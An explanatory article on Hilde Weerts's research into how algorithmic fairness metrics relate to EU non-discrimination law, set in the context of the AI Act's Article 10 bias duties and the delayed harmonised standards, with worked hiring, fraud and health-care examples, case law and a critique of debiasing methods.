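# Hilde Weerts on bias and fairness in the EU AI Act's harmonised standards

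## The AI Act's bias rules, the standards behind them, and Weerts's work

Hilde Weerts is a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology who studies how numerical measures of algorithmic fairness relate to European non-discrimination law. That relation has become a practical problem under the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act requires companies that build certain AI systems to deal with bias, but leaves most of the detail to technical standards that expert committees are still writing.

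The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software, along with credit scoring, among the high-risk uses, which face the Act's strictest product requirements. A company that sells such software, called a "provider" in the Act, must look for bias in its data and act on what it finds. A European standard will eventually describe how. If the company follows that standard, regulators must start from the assumption that it has met the Act's requirements. If an employer then rejects an applicant with the software's help and the applicant sues under discrimination law, the judge will look at that vacancy, that rejection and the employer's reasons. The standard does not bind the judge on any of these. Weerts's work is relevant to how much of the judge's assessment a standard can anticipate.

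### What Article 10 requires

Article 10 of the Act covers the data used to train, tune and test a model. If a system involves no training, the article applies only to the test data. The European Commission's *Article 10* page lists the practices a provider must follow, two of which directly concern bias. Point (f) requires the provider to examine the data for possible biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety, harm fundamental rights, or "lead to discrimination prohibited under Union law". Point (g) requires it to take "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" the biases it has identified.

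Point (f) puts special weight on cases where a system's outputs shape its later inputs. Suppose the CV sorter learns from a firm's past hires, and the firm then hires the people the sorter ranks highest. Next year's training data will consist largely of those candidates, so a slight preference can become a strong one. Other points on the list bear on bias less directly. Point (d), for instance, requires a provider to formulate its assumptions about what the data measure and represent. A firm makes a fairly large assumption of this kind if it treats "was hired and stayed two years" as a record of who is a good employee.

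Points (f) and (g) specify no fairness metric (a figure that summarises how a system's outcomes or errors differ between groups or individuals), no list of groups to compare, and no size of difference at which a provider has to act. What they require depends almost entirely on what counts as "appropriate". They also refer to prohibited discrimination, which legislators defined elsewhere and courts apply case by case. Two careful providers could read the same lines and do quite different things, which is a large part of why the industry wants a standard.

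Data protection law also restricts checks for bias. To find out whether its software ranks applicants from ethnic minorities lower, a provider needs data on applicants' ethnic origin, which EU law treats as a special category of personal data that companies may not normally process. Article 10 originally contained an exception for this purpose. In July 2026 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the exception to a new Article 4a and widened it. A provider of a high-risk system may use such data only where this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. It must restrict access, keep the data from other parties, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. Companies that use high-risk systems, and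 those that build or use other AI systems and models, may now rely on the exception too, though the wider permission expressly creates no duty to look for bias.

### From a Commission request to a presumption of conformity

A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request to support an EU law, with its reference published in the EU's Official Journal. The process is long, and a provider gets the legal benefit of following the standard only once that reference is published.

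A harmonised standard starts with a standardisation request, in which the Commission sets out the legal requirements it wants covered. The Commission sent its request for the AI Act in May 2023 to CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for standardisation and for electrotechnical standardisation, which are private organisations, not EU institutions. The Commission's questions and answers on the subject list ten areas in the request, including risk management, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity and the "governance and quality of datasets". Neither bias nor non-discrimination is a separate area. The bias duties in points (f) and (g) fall under datasets, so the people who write the standards on bias work alongside those who cover labelling, cleaning and missing values.

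JTC 21, a joint technical committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. Its members come from industry, civil society and universities, and they join through their national standards institutes. Commission officials attend the plenary, working group and task group meetings as counsellors and observers. They can point out early where a draft departs from the Act, but they do not write the text.

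Once CEN and CENELEC have published a standard, the Commission reviews its substance against the Act. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes the reference in the Official Journal, and an annex to the standard shows which clauses correspond to which legal requirements. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, states that a standard gives no presumption of conformity without that publication. A provider can learn a good deal from following such a standard to the letter, but must still prove compliance from scratch.

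Once the reference is in place, a system that complies with the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. They can still try to show that the system falls short, but according to the Commission, the burden of proof is then on them. Providers do not have to use the standard and can demonstrate compliance by other means, at their own expense and risk.

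*Article 40*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, limits the presumption of conformity "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". For high-risk systems, those requirements are the Act's own, and the European Commission's amended request to the two committees relates the presumption to Articles 9 to 15. If a dataset standard left out feedback loops, for example, a provider that followed it would have no presumption on feedback loops. Discrimination law lies outside those articles, in separate EU directives and national statutes. Under Article 77, as amended in 2026, national bodies that protect the right to non-discrimination keep all their existing powers and can obtain a provider's documentation through the market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act. Such a body could still conclude that an employer had discriminated, even if the bias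 documentation was complete and complied with the standard.

Conformity could still be useful in a discrimination case. An employer would presumably put it in evidence, and a court might take it as a sign of care, although care is not the legal test.

### What discrimination law asks

EU law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably on the basis of a protected characteristic such as sex, ethnic origin or religion. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule or practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without objective justification. To rely on the defence of objective justification, whoever applies the rule or practice has to show that it pursues a legitimate aim by means that are suitable, necessary and proportionate.

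Suppose an employer uses CV-sorting software to hire a logistics planner. If the software marks applicants down because they are women, that is direct discrimination, which the employer generally cannot justify. Now suppose the software never sees an applicant's sex but applies a neutral rule that marks down anyone with a gap of more than a year in their employment. If more women than men in the applicant pool have taken such breaks, for example to look after children, the rule puts women at a disadvantage, and the employer has to justify it. The employer might say that it needs people who know current planning software, which is a legitimate aim. A court would still have to decide whether a career gap is a suitable sign of outdated knowledge, whether the rule is necessary when a half-hour skills test would find out the same thing and exclude fewer women, and whether the benefit to the employer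 is proportionate to the harm. An airline that applied the same rule to pilots because they need recent flying experience might get a different answer from the same court, even if the rule disadvantaged women to the same extent.

So whether the rule is lawful depends on facts about the job, the alternatives and the reasons for the rule, and the software provider may know none of them. Article 10 binds the provider, which builds the system, but a rejected applicant will usually sue the employer that used it.

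The burden of proof differs too. Under the EU's equality directives, once an applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none. Under the AI Act, if a provider has followed a harmonised standard, the authority must prove that the provider has not complied with the Act. An employer that buys a conforming product does not get this protection for its own hiring, but it could easily assume that it does because Article 10 mentions prohibited discrimination.

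### The position in December 2026

The standards are late. CEN and CENELEC missed both the initial deadline of April 2025 and an extension to August 2025, according to the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, last updated on 21 October 2026. In October 2025 their technical boards adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes as an exceptional package of measures, aimed at making the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. One measure was to ask JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active in the work to finish six of the most delayed drafts. A small group of insiders can probably write faster, but it also means fewer people take part in settling the final wording on topics such as bias.

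The Digital Omnibus, dated 8 July 2026 and in force since 27 July, postpones the requirements for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Its recitals give the delayed standards as one of the reasons. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by the EU safety legislation listed in Annex I. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Discrimination law has no such transition period, so an employer that sorts CVs by software can face a discrimination claim over it even before Article 10 applies to the product.

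One standard, EN 18286, has been published and now gives providers a presumption of conformity. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. The standard covers quality management systems for organisations that provide AI systems. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its application as a harmonised standard to 14 October, after the Commission published the reference in the Official Journal by Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Between those dates, following the standard gave providers no presumption of conformity. A good quality management system may help a company remember to check for bias, but it doesn't replace a standard on datasets. According to European Parliament Research, all the other standards, including those on bias and datasets, were still under development on 21 October, so no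 provider could yet obtain a presumption of conformity for its handling of bias under Article 10.

In July 2025 a non-governmental organisation complained about how the committees work to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions. According to the Ombudsman's summary in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the organisation objected that private bodies were designing potentially far-reaching standards and that the Commission had not done enough to make the process transparent, inclusive and accountable. The Ombudsman issued a decision in the case on 25 November 2026 and announced it two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

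Anjinho found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standard-setting bodies to account, that its review of finished standards was meaningful, and that it was working to involve more of civil society. She still encouraged it to use its means to get those bodies to make their procedures more open, and made a series of suggestions. This is fairly mild, but the concern behind it applies to bias with some force. If a standard fixes which groups a provider has to compare, somebody on a committee chose those groups, and the people left out have an interest in knowing who chose them and why.

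### Hilde Weerts

Weerts is an assistant professor in Mathematics and Computer Science at Eindhoven. Her best-known link to the regulators is a January 2026 report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, an article in the university's magazine, Cursor, describes how the report came about. Organisations were increasingly using fairness methods, which are mathematical techniques to detect or prevent discrimination in algorithms. Tim Peute, a researcher and policy adviser at the Institute, told Cursor that it was unclear whether these methods overlapped enough with how lawyers assess discrimination, and the Institute asked Weerts to find out. The question also mattered to the Institute because, as one of the Dutch fundamental rights authorities under the AI Act, it may end up reading providers' bias files. Weerts also helped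 write NTA 8047, a voluntary Dutch agreement on testing profiling algorithms. CAIS's *Standardising Justice in the Algorithmic Society*, the web page of a working group at a German centre for internet research, lists her as a participant. Miriam Fahimi of the University of Paderborn and Raphaële Xenidis of Sciences Po in Paris lead the group, which studies how experts in the EU's standardisation bodies turn bias, fairness and fundamental rights into measurable norms and procedures.

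Weerts's membership of a group that studies standard-setting does not mean she sits on JTC 21, and she does not appear to have published anything devoted solely to the CEN and CENELEC standards. Her research covers fairness metrics, the techniques developers use to improve them, and the law. Many of its implications for a European bias standard are therefore inferences rather than positions she has taken on the drafts.

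## Why a fairness metric cannot settle whether an algorithm discriminates

*Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023) argues that in most cases there is no fixed value a fairness metric must reach for software to comply with discrimination law. The researchers, who come from both computer science and law, start from the old problem that equality has no content until someone specifies who should be equal to whom, and in what respect. A developer settles this once by choosing a formula, while a court settles it again in every case. *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (Weerts, 2026), the report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, works out in practical detail where fairness metrics and discrimination law overlap.

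### What the common metrics measure

Most of the metrics in use compare groups, and the arithmetic is simple.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Selection rate | people in the group whom the algorithm selects ÷ all people in the group |
| Demographic parity | selection rate of group A = selection rate of group B |
| Conditional demographic parity | the same equality, but only among people who share a relevant attribute, such as experience |
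| False positive rate | actual negatives whom the algorithm selects ÷ all actual negatives |
| False negative rate | actual positives whom the algorithm rejects ÷ all actual positives |

In CV sorting, the false negative rate is the chance that the software rejects a suitable applicant. In fraud detection, being selected is a burden, so the more important measure is usually the false positive rate, the chance that an innocent person is investigated.

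Each metric rests on a view of what justifies a difference between groups or individuals. A developer who chooses demographic parity assumes that applicants' recorded suitability should not affect their group's share of interviews, perhaps because the records are biased or reflect an injustice that the developer does not want to repeat. A developer who chooses equalised odds, which requires equal false positive and false negative rates, treats the records as a good reason to select more people from one group. Weerts and colleagues observe that anyone who uses this metric to distribute a benefit accepts the status quo. Equal calibration requires scores to mean the same thing in every group, so that 70 per cent of the people in each group who score 0.7 turn out to be positives. Metrics that compare individuals also depend on a judgement, because they require similar treatment for similar people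 and somebody has to define "similar".

These views conflict in practice. Suppose that 60 of 100 male applicants and 30 of 100 female applicants are suitable, and that the software rejects 10 per cent of suitable applicants and selects 10 per cent of unsuitable ones, whatever their sex. It then selects 58 men and 34 women. The error rates are equal, but the selection rates are far apart, so demographic parity fails. Lowering the threshold for women until the selection rates match would make the error rates unequal. Weerts and colleagues note that when the share of positives differs between groups, no two of demographic parity, equalised odds and equal calibration can hold at once. A developer who reports that a system "is fair" by one of these metrics has therefore chosen one view of fairness over the others, often without realising it.

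### One selection, three comparisons

Weerts gives the example of an employer that wants to know whether its CV-selection software treats men and women differently. The table shows the selection rates in this example and the gap between them, as both a difference and a ratio.

| Applicants compared | Men | Women | Difference | Ratio, women to men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
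| Little experience | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Much experience | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The four-fifths rule, a popular American rule of thumb, treats a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign. Weerts does not apply it to these figures. Under the rule, the same software used on the same pool of applicants would fail overall and among the less experienced applicants, but pass among the experienced ones.

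The overall rates also imply that half of the male applicants have much experience, but only about 6 per cent of the women. If the software selected less experienced women at the same rate as less experienced men, 0.40, the overall rate for women would rise only to about 0.42. On this reckoning, differences in experience account for roughly two thirds of the gap between men's and women's overall rates. The other third comes from something else, which the employer should look into.

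The same table could describe hiring for a senior planner or a trainee, but whether the two thirds is justified depends on which job it is. For a senior planner, comparing people with similar experience seems sensible. For a trainee, the employer may have no good reason to reward experience at all, and conditioning on it would hide the disadvantage that a court should examine.

Sample size also affects how to interpret a difference in selection rates. If only ten of the CVs are from women, selecting one more or one fewer changes their rate by ten percentage points. With thousands of CVs, a difference of 0.001 can be statistically significant but too small to matter. A significance test helps to rule out chance, but Weerts stresses that a difference is never problematic just because it is statistically significant.

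### Four choices behind a comparison

The legal test for indirect discrimination also compares outcomes between groups, so a metric can approximate it fairly closely. According to Weerts, how closely depends on which outcome the analyst compares, which personal characteristic defines the groups, which population they come from, and how large a difference calls for action.

The outcome has to capture a disadvantage to a person, which has a broad meaning in law. A fraud check counts even if it leads to no penalty, because it exposes the person to the risk of one. A higher average risk score can also count, even if it does not always reach the cut-off for a check. Selection rates and error rates are suitable measures of such disadvantages. Weerts finds calibration and AUC less useful for the legal test. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, measures how well scores separate positives from negatives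 across all possible cut-offs. If a fraud model has a lower AUC for Dutch nationals than for foreigners, it ranks Dutch nationals less reliably, but an investigator cannot tell from the AUC which group receives higher scores or suffers more false accusations at the cut-off in use. Calibration has a similar limitation, because a score can correspond to the same likelihood of fraud in both groups even when many more members of one group score above the cut-off. Weerts still considers such measures potentially crucial for finding out why a difference arises.

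Measuring error rates requires knowing the correct answers. A fraud agency generally knows who committed fraud only among the people it has already investigated, and without further assumptions it cannot reliably estimate its error rates for everyone else. The algorithm's output may also not be the final outcome. If a recruiter works from the ranking, what happens to an applicant depends on how much the recruiter trusts it.

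Which characteristics to test depends on the sector. In employment, EU law covers racial or ethnic origin, sex, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. Weerts and colleagues explain that, for access to goods and services, the EU directives cover only racial or ethnic origin and sex, and that they do not cover income in either field. Deciding which combinations to test is harder. Facial recognition can fail most often for darker-skinned women, and separate tests by sex and by skin colour may understate this. Yet in *Parris*, the EU's Court of Justice declined to find discrimination on age and sexual orientation combined when the claimant could not prove it on either ground alone. Testing only what the courts clearly recognise could therefore miss a serious harm, but testing every combination soon leaves too few people in each group.

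Under the law, the reference population is people in a comparable situation. If a tax authority audits small firms in one industry, the relevant ethnic make-up is that of the industry, not the whole country. An employer usually has data on its applicants but may know nothing about suitable people who never applied. Courts and their critics also disagree about whom to compare. In disputes over "neutral" dress codes, comparing religious with non-religious employees suggests that the rule does not single out a group, since many religious employees can easily comply. Comparing employees whose religion requires visible dress with everyone else shows that the first group bears the whole burden.

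Developers would most like a number for how large a difference between groups must be to suggest discrimination, but the case law offers little help. In *Kalliri*, the Court objected to a minimum height of 1.70 metres for police recruits because it disadvantaged "far more women than men". In *Seymour-Smith*, 77.4 per cent of men and 68.9 per cent of women met a rule requiring two years' employment, and the Court thought that, on the face of it, the percentage of women was not considerably smaller. Weerts and colleagues find no consistent use of statistics in such judgments. They see more of a principle in *YS v NK*, a case about cuts to large pensions. The Advocate General, who advises the Court, reasoned that the cuts would affect more men mainly because men still earned more, so the cuts did not deepen an existing inequality and needed less justification. On that view, the law can treat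 two differences of the same size differently, depending on whether they deepen an existing inequality.

The 2026 report is stricter than the Court was in *Seymour-Smith*. Weerts treats any difference in rates as a distinction in law, which then needs a justification, whereas the Court seemed willing to dismiss a modest gap before asking for one. A committee that wanted to write a threshold into a standard would first have to decide whether it was a test for finding a distinction or for justifying one.

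Weerts rejects the four-fifths rule for the Netherlands because it comes from guidelines on American employment law, which does not apply there. This is correct, but a European committee could still adopt 80 per cent as its own figure. The 2023 paper makes the better objection that legal compliance does not translate into any single threshold. Even in the United States, as Weerts notes, the ratio alone neither proves nor disproves discrimination. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, criticise computer scientists for taking one part of American discrimination law, turning it into a metric named after the whole doctrine, and building it into popular fairness software.

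### Objective justification, step by step

When a difference requires justification, the employer has to defend the practice, and statistics help more with some parts of that defence than with others.

Fairness metrics are of almost no help in judging whether an algorithm has a legitimate aim. Saving recruiters' time or carrying out a legal duty will normally qualify, and Weerts expects few algorithms to fail this requirement, though an organisation should write down exactly which aim it is pursuing.

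Suitability depends on whether the selection criteria help to achieve the aim, which is largely an empirical question. An inspectorate, for example, can compare its algorithm with a random sample to see which finds more violations for the same number of inspections. A hiring model's accuracy is not enough to prove suitability, though Weerts and colleagues accept that a court might find it persuasive. If the model learned from biased hiring decisions, high accuracy means that it copies those decisions well. Accuracy can also drop when the employer uses the model on different applicants or the labour market changes.

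Each criterion should also have a sensible connection to the job. Weerts gives the example of software that, because of past age discrimination, lowers applicants' scores for having more years of experience. With a complex model, an employer may be unable to explain why the part that causes the difference is relevant and indispensable, and Weerts thinks it is then difficult, if not impossible, to justify the difference. Legal opinion is divided, and the 2023 paper quotes a prediction that most indirect discrimination by machine-learning systems will pass the Court's proportionality test. The disagreement is probably about whether judges will accept good predictions as a reason in themselves or insist on understanding the criteria.

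Whether the algorithm is necessary depends on the alternatives, which need not involve an algorithm. Weerts counts an alternative as reasonable even if it costs marginally more or works slightly less well. Conditional selection rates can help with part of this assessment. If the gap between men and women disappears among people with equal experience, and the employer shows that the job requires that experience, then a selection method with no gap would be less effective. The statistics can support only the first of these two premises. A metric calculated on the current software also does not measure how other methods would perform, so someone has to look for alternatives and test them to learn whether a better one exists.

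The remaining question is whether the benefit is proportionate to the harm. Selection rates alone don't determine this, because a tool that saves a recruiter an hour a week could have the same rates as one that keeps unqualified people out of operating theatres. Weerts sees no way to fix the answer in advance.

A metric can therefore flag an algorithm that does not discriminate or miss one that does, as *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026), a paper on monitoring hiring algorithms, points out. Like Weerts, the paper still recommends metrics for spotting risks.

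### A common baseline statistic

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, propose that courts deciding case by case should still all start from the same kind of evidence. They agree that judges must choose the groups and thresholds, and defend this flexibility as a deliberate feature of EU law. But they worry that algorithmic discrimination is harder to notice than human discrimination. A rejected applicant sees no hostile interviewer and doesn't know how the software treated everyone else, so intuition, on which judges have relied heavily, is less helpful.

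Wachter and colleagues find that courts have often asked, in effect, whether the protected group makes up most of the people disadvantaged. This test works tolerably for women, who are about half the population, but badly for minorities. For example, a company with 100 white and 10 black employees could disadvantage all 10 black employees and still pass the test by disadvantaging 10 white employees as well.

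Their alternative is conditional demographic disparity. Among people who share an attribute *R*, such as level of experience, it compares two proportions:

*A<sub>R</sub>* = protected people with *R* who receive the benefit ÷ all people with *R* who receive it

*D<sub>R</sub>* = protected people with *R* who miss out ÷ all people with *R* who miss out

There is a disparity if *D<sub>R</sub>* is greater than *A<sub>R</sub>*. Wachter and colleagues illustrate this with the classic example of graduate admissions at Berkeley. In published figures for six departments, women were 32 per cent of those admitted and 46 per cent of those rejected, which looks like bias against them. But women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. With each department weighted by its number of applicants, women made up 42 per cent of admissions and 40 per cent of rejections,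 a small difference in their favour.

The paper acknowledges the proposal's limits. A judge still has to decide whether conditioning on department or experience is acceptable, and how much disparity is too much. Searching through every possible attribute will also turn up some disparities by chance. The paper recommends using the statistic to report the size of a difference, without a pass or fail, so that claimants and defendants can argue from the same figures.

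Weerts agrees with much of this. The 2026 report describes conditional group comparisons as generally thought to come closest to the Court's test for indirect discrimination, if the analyst sets them up properly. Weerts also sees an advantage in comparing the make-up of groups, as Wachter and colleagues do, because the analyst can use an outside reference population. For instance, a journalist who knows only which students won places on a computer science course can compare them with school-leavers who took the relevant subjects.

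Weerts cautions that such proportions are harder to interpret, as the recruitment example shows. If 100 men and 100 women had applied, women would make up about 58 per cent of the less experienced applicants selected, which sounds like an advantage, but also 69 per cent of those rejected. Selection rates of 0.40 and 0.30 show the disadvantage much more directly. Weerts asks organisations to explain why a metric suits the particular algorithm, and does not recommend one baseline for every case.

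### When a proxy amounts to direct discrimination

Group comparisons are designed for indirect discrimination and can miss direct discrimination altogether. Employers generally cannot defend direct discrimination as objectively justified. The 2026 report says it is broadly accepted that leaving protected characteristics out of a model's inputs is enough to avoid direct discrimination, but adds in a footnote that some proxies may still fall under the ban. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) sets out when that might happen.

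A proxy is an input that stands in for something else, as a postcode can stand in for ethnicity in a segregated city. Under the test the authors propose, the proxy must have an "inextricable link" to a protected characteristic, and the model must use it in a way that treats a person less favourably. In *Dekker*, the Court found such a link between pregnancy and sex. In *Maruko*, it recognised one between marriage and sexual orientation where same-sex couples could not marry. In *Jyske Finans*, it found no such link between country of birth and ethnic origin, because people born in one country may have many ethnic origins. From these and similar cases, the authors infer that a strong correlation is not enough, and that the criterion must be one that would not have applied to the person but for the protected characteristic. No court has stated this rule expressly, and the authors acknowledge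 that judges have approached the matter intuitively and sometimes inconsistently.

A summary number can hide such a link. The authors examined a dataset of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census, with a field for each person's relationship to the householder. The association between that field and sex was only 0.271 on a scale from 0 to 1, because many categories, such as "own child", included many people of both sexes. Yet 19,715 men and one woman were listed as "husband", and 2,328 women and three men as "wife". A model that gave people lower scores for being a "wife" would almost certainly be using an inextricable proxy for sex. All 23 people born in Laos were in a single racial category, but the authors doubt that a court would accept that link, because the group is so small and because of the ruling in *Jyske Finans*.

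An investigator can test whether a model uses a proxy by changing that input and seeing whether the person's score falls. The proxy must have a significant influence on the result, but it need not be the main cause. The test is much harder when the proxy is a combination of inputs. For example, attendance at a particular school may reveal little about an applicant's sex until the model combines it with a graduation year from before the school admitted girls.

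Amazon's experimental recruitment software penalised CVs for phrases such as "women's chess team". Suppose a developer had kept that penalty but raised other women's scores until men and women had equal selection rates. The software would satisfy demographic parity, but a chess player who lost an interview because of the penalty could still have a claim for direct discrimination. The 2024 test might detect this, though Weerts and colleagues offer it only as a way to find warning signs. A model can pass the test and still discriminate directly in some other way, and they acknowledge the risk that practitioners might treat a pass as a certificate of non-discrimination.

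## What technical corrections miss, and what practitioners report

A developer who keeps the chess-team penalty and raises other women's scores to compensate is using a crude debiasing method. Debiasing methods change data, training or decision thresholds so that a model scores better on a fairness metric. Computer scientists have proposed hundreds of them in the past decade. Weerts expects most of them to do little against discrimination, because they close a gap between groups regardless of what caused it.

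### Fairness as a limit on optimisation

The usual approach is to look for the model with the best predictive performance among those that keep a chosen metric within bounds. With accuracy as the measure of performance and demographic parity as the metric, the developer's problem is:

maximise accuracy, subject to |selection rate of group A − selection rate of group B| ≤ *ε*

Here *ε* is the largest gap the developer will accept. In *It's complicated*, a paper on fairness and the AI Act, Meding (2025) distinguishes three stages at which a developer can intervene. Before training, the developer can alter the data, for example until sex and selection no longer correlate. During training, the developer can penalise the model for errors affecting a minority group. After training, the developer can change how the model's scores turn into decisions without changing the model itself.

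Separate decision thresholds are the simplest example. Most models give each person a score, and the organisation selects everyone above a threshold. If too few women are selected, the developer lowers the threshold for women, and more of them get interviews, including more who are unsuitable. Software often chooses the thresholds automatically, picking the pair that meets the fairness limit with the smallest loss of accuracy.

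A cut-off also expresses a view about mistakes. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, which appeared in a journal in 2025, use a standard formula to show this. If a score of 0.7 really means a 70 per cent chance, the best cut-off is

*t* = (*c*<sub>FP</sub> − *c*<sub>TN</sub>) ÷ (*c*<sub>FP</sub> − *c*<sub>TN</sub> + *c*<sub>FN</sub> − *c*<sub>TP</sub>)

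where each *c* is the cost of a false positive, true negative, false negative or true positive. Suppose correct decisions cost a lender nothing, and a loan that goes bad costs it four times as much as turning away a good borrower. The cut-off is then 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8. Lowering it to 0.6 for one group amounts to treating a bad loan to that group as only one and a half times as costly as a wrongful refusal. There may be good reasons for that, but a developer who lets software find the cut-offs has made the judgement without considering it.

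Goodhart's law, which gives the paper its title, holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Weerts raised the same worry with Cursor, saying that if a developer requires an algorithm to select equal numbers of men and women, "there are a billion ways to achieve that", and it is far from obvious that they fit the reason for wanting equality.

### One gap, three causes

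If a fraud model wrongly flags more honest people in one group than in another, it may be predicting less well for that group. The training data may contain too few people from the group or lack information that matters for them. For example, a heart-disease model with no record of diabetes in pregnancy is missing an important predictor for women. In 2022, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that exam-monitoring software could discriminate indirectly if its face detection worked less well for students with darker skin.

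A developer can improve weak predictions by collecting more data, adding more informative inputs, or comparing candidate models group by group, since models with similar overall accuracy may make their mistakes on different people. Changing a cut-off only trades one kind of mistake for another.

A second possible cause is an invalid target variable. Weerts describes a widely used commercial algorithm in the United States that allocated extra health care. It predicted each patient's future costs as a stand-in for medical need. Patients of colour were on average less well insured, so the health system spent less on them, and they received lower risk scores than white patients who were equally ill. When researchers used a more relevant target, such as the presence of chronic conditions, the scores became less skewed.

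A debiasing method could have equalised selection rates between the two groups and left cost as the target. But within each group, the algorithm would still have prioritised the patients with the highest costs, who are not necessarily the sickest. If patients of colour were also ill more often, equal rates would have left too many of them without help.

Human judgements can corrupt a target in the same way. An audit of the Dutch student finance agency DUO found that staff who manually selected students for home visits chose those with a non-European migration background six times as often as those of Dutch or European origin. A model trained on such choices would learn to repeat them. The agency would need new labels, ideally from a random sample labelled by assessors with better training and instructions. Equalising the error rates would not be enough, because nobody knows which of the old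 labels are wrong.

Accurate data can also reflect an unequal society. In the Netherlands, migration background correlates with income and education, so a model that predicts job prospects well will reproduce those differences. Whether to correct for them, and by how much, is a moral and legal question that better measurement won't settle. Sometimes the best remedy is outside the model. One professional Weerts interviewed pointed out that some groups face more checks because they more often submit the wrong information or don't know that they owe a payment. Telling them in advance could prevent both the mistake and the check.

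An invalid target and an unequal society can produce the same statistical association, so an analyst cannot tell them apart using the dataset alone. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as research on access to health care or a comparison of costs with chronic conditions. Deleting the obvious proxies does not help much either, because if the target is associated with ethnicity, an accurate model will usually recover the association from the remaining inputs.

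### Levelling down, and where thresholds help

Suppose a model finds 90 of every 100 patients with a disease in group A but only 70 in group B, with the same false positive rate in both. If the developer cannot improve the scores for group B, an algorithm that enforces equal error rates can still close the gap by making the model worse for group A. Weerts and colleagues analyse a method by the computer scientists Hardt, Price and Srebro that does this by choosing at random between a higher and a lower cut-off. In this example, 20 more of every 100 patients with the disease in group A would go without treatment, and nobody in group B would be better off. Philosophers call this levelling down. Because the choice of cut-off is random, two patients with identical records can also receive different decisions.

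According to the paper, hiring may be different because when the number of interviews is fixed, a place one applicant loses goes to another. A loss for group A can therefore be a gain for group B. If group B has suffered historical injustice, that may be a reason to accept the trade-off.

Weerts and colleagues also identify cases where separate thresholds could work well. Suppose managers mark every woman's performance about five points too low. A common cut-off of 70 then requires women to perform at 75 and men at 70, and lowering the women's cut-off to 65 restores a single standard. This works only if the bias is roughly uniform. If managers undervalue only some women, the lower cut-off also helps women they marked fairly and may still exclude those they marked down most.

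Thresholds may also suit cases where scores are accurate but unjust circumstances have held one group back. The paper's argument for demographic parity in these cases holds only if the groups have equal innate potential and everyone benefits from being selected. Many applicants benefit from an interview, but treatment with severe side effects benefits only people who are ill. If poor access to nutritious food has made a disease more common in group A, equal treatment rates would deny treatment to some of the people the injustice has harmed.

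The most persuasive example of optimisation in *The Neutrality Fallacy* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2024) is medical appointment scheduling. Clinics often double-book slots for patients who seem likely to miss them, so groups with higher predicted no-show rates wait longer when they do turn up. Researchers changed the scheduling objective to minimise the wait of the group that would wait longest. This reduced the disparity at a similar cost to the clinic, and the predictions did not have to change. The method probably worked because it minimised the harm itself, waiting time, rather than a proxy for it.

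Champion's *On Values in Fairness Optimization with Machine Learning* makes a more general point in favour of such methods: fairness criteria, though controversial, draw attention to the several objectives that many prediction problems have. A developer who maximises accuracy alone has also chosen among them. This is compatible with Weerts's objection to optimising a metric before anyone has established why the groups differ.

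### When a correction counts as positive action

Separate cut-offs also raise a legal problem, because they treat a man and a woman with the same score differently. They could be defended as positive action, meaning measures to redress past disadvantage, such as outreach, training or quotas. EU law generally permits positive action but does not require it, and the Court of Justice has been strict about quotas.

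In *Kalanke*, the Court rejected a policy that gave women "absolute and unconditional priority" over equally qualified men where women were under-represented. In *Marschall*, it accepted a similar preference because an individual man's circumstances could still override it. In *Abrahamsson*, it rejected a university's policy of appointing a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man. Weerts and colleagues conclude that few debiasing methods would pass these tests. An employer might be allowed to treat scores within 0.05 of each other as a tie and prefer the under-represented group, if someone genuinely reviews each case. An automatic adjustment would probably fail. Even treating the scores as a tie is debatable, since a judge would have to decide whether 0.90 and 0.92 represent equal qualifications.

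The paper's main argument, however, is that many corrections are not positive action. Calling a correction a preference assumes that the uncorrected data, model and decision rule were neutral. If appraisals understate women's performance, adjusting for this removes an advantage that men already had. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights took a similar view in 2023, when the dating app Breeze asked whether it could adjust its algorithm so that users with darker skin or of non-Dutch origin were recommended as often as others. The Institute held that this would not be preferential treatment and that Breeze was obliged to act.

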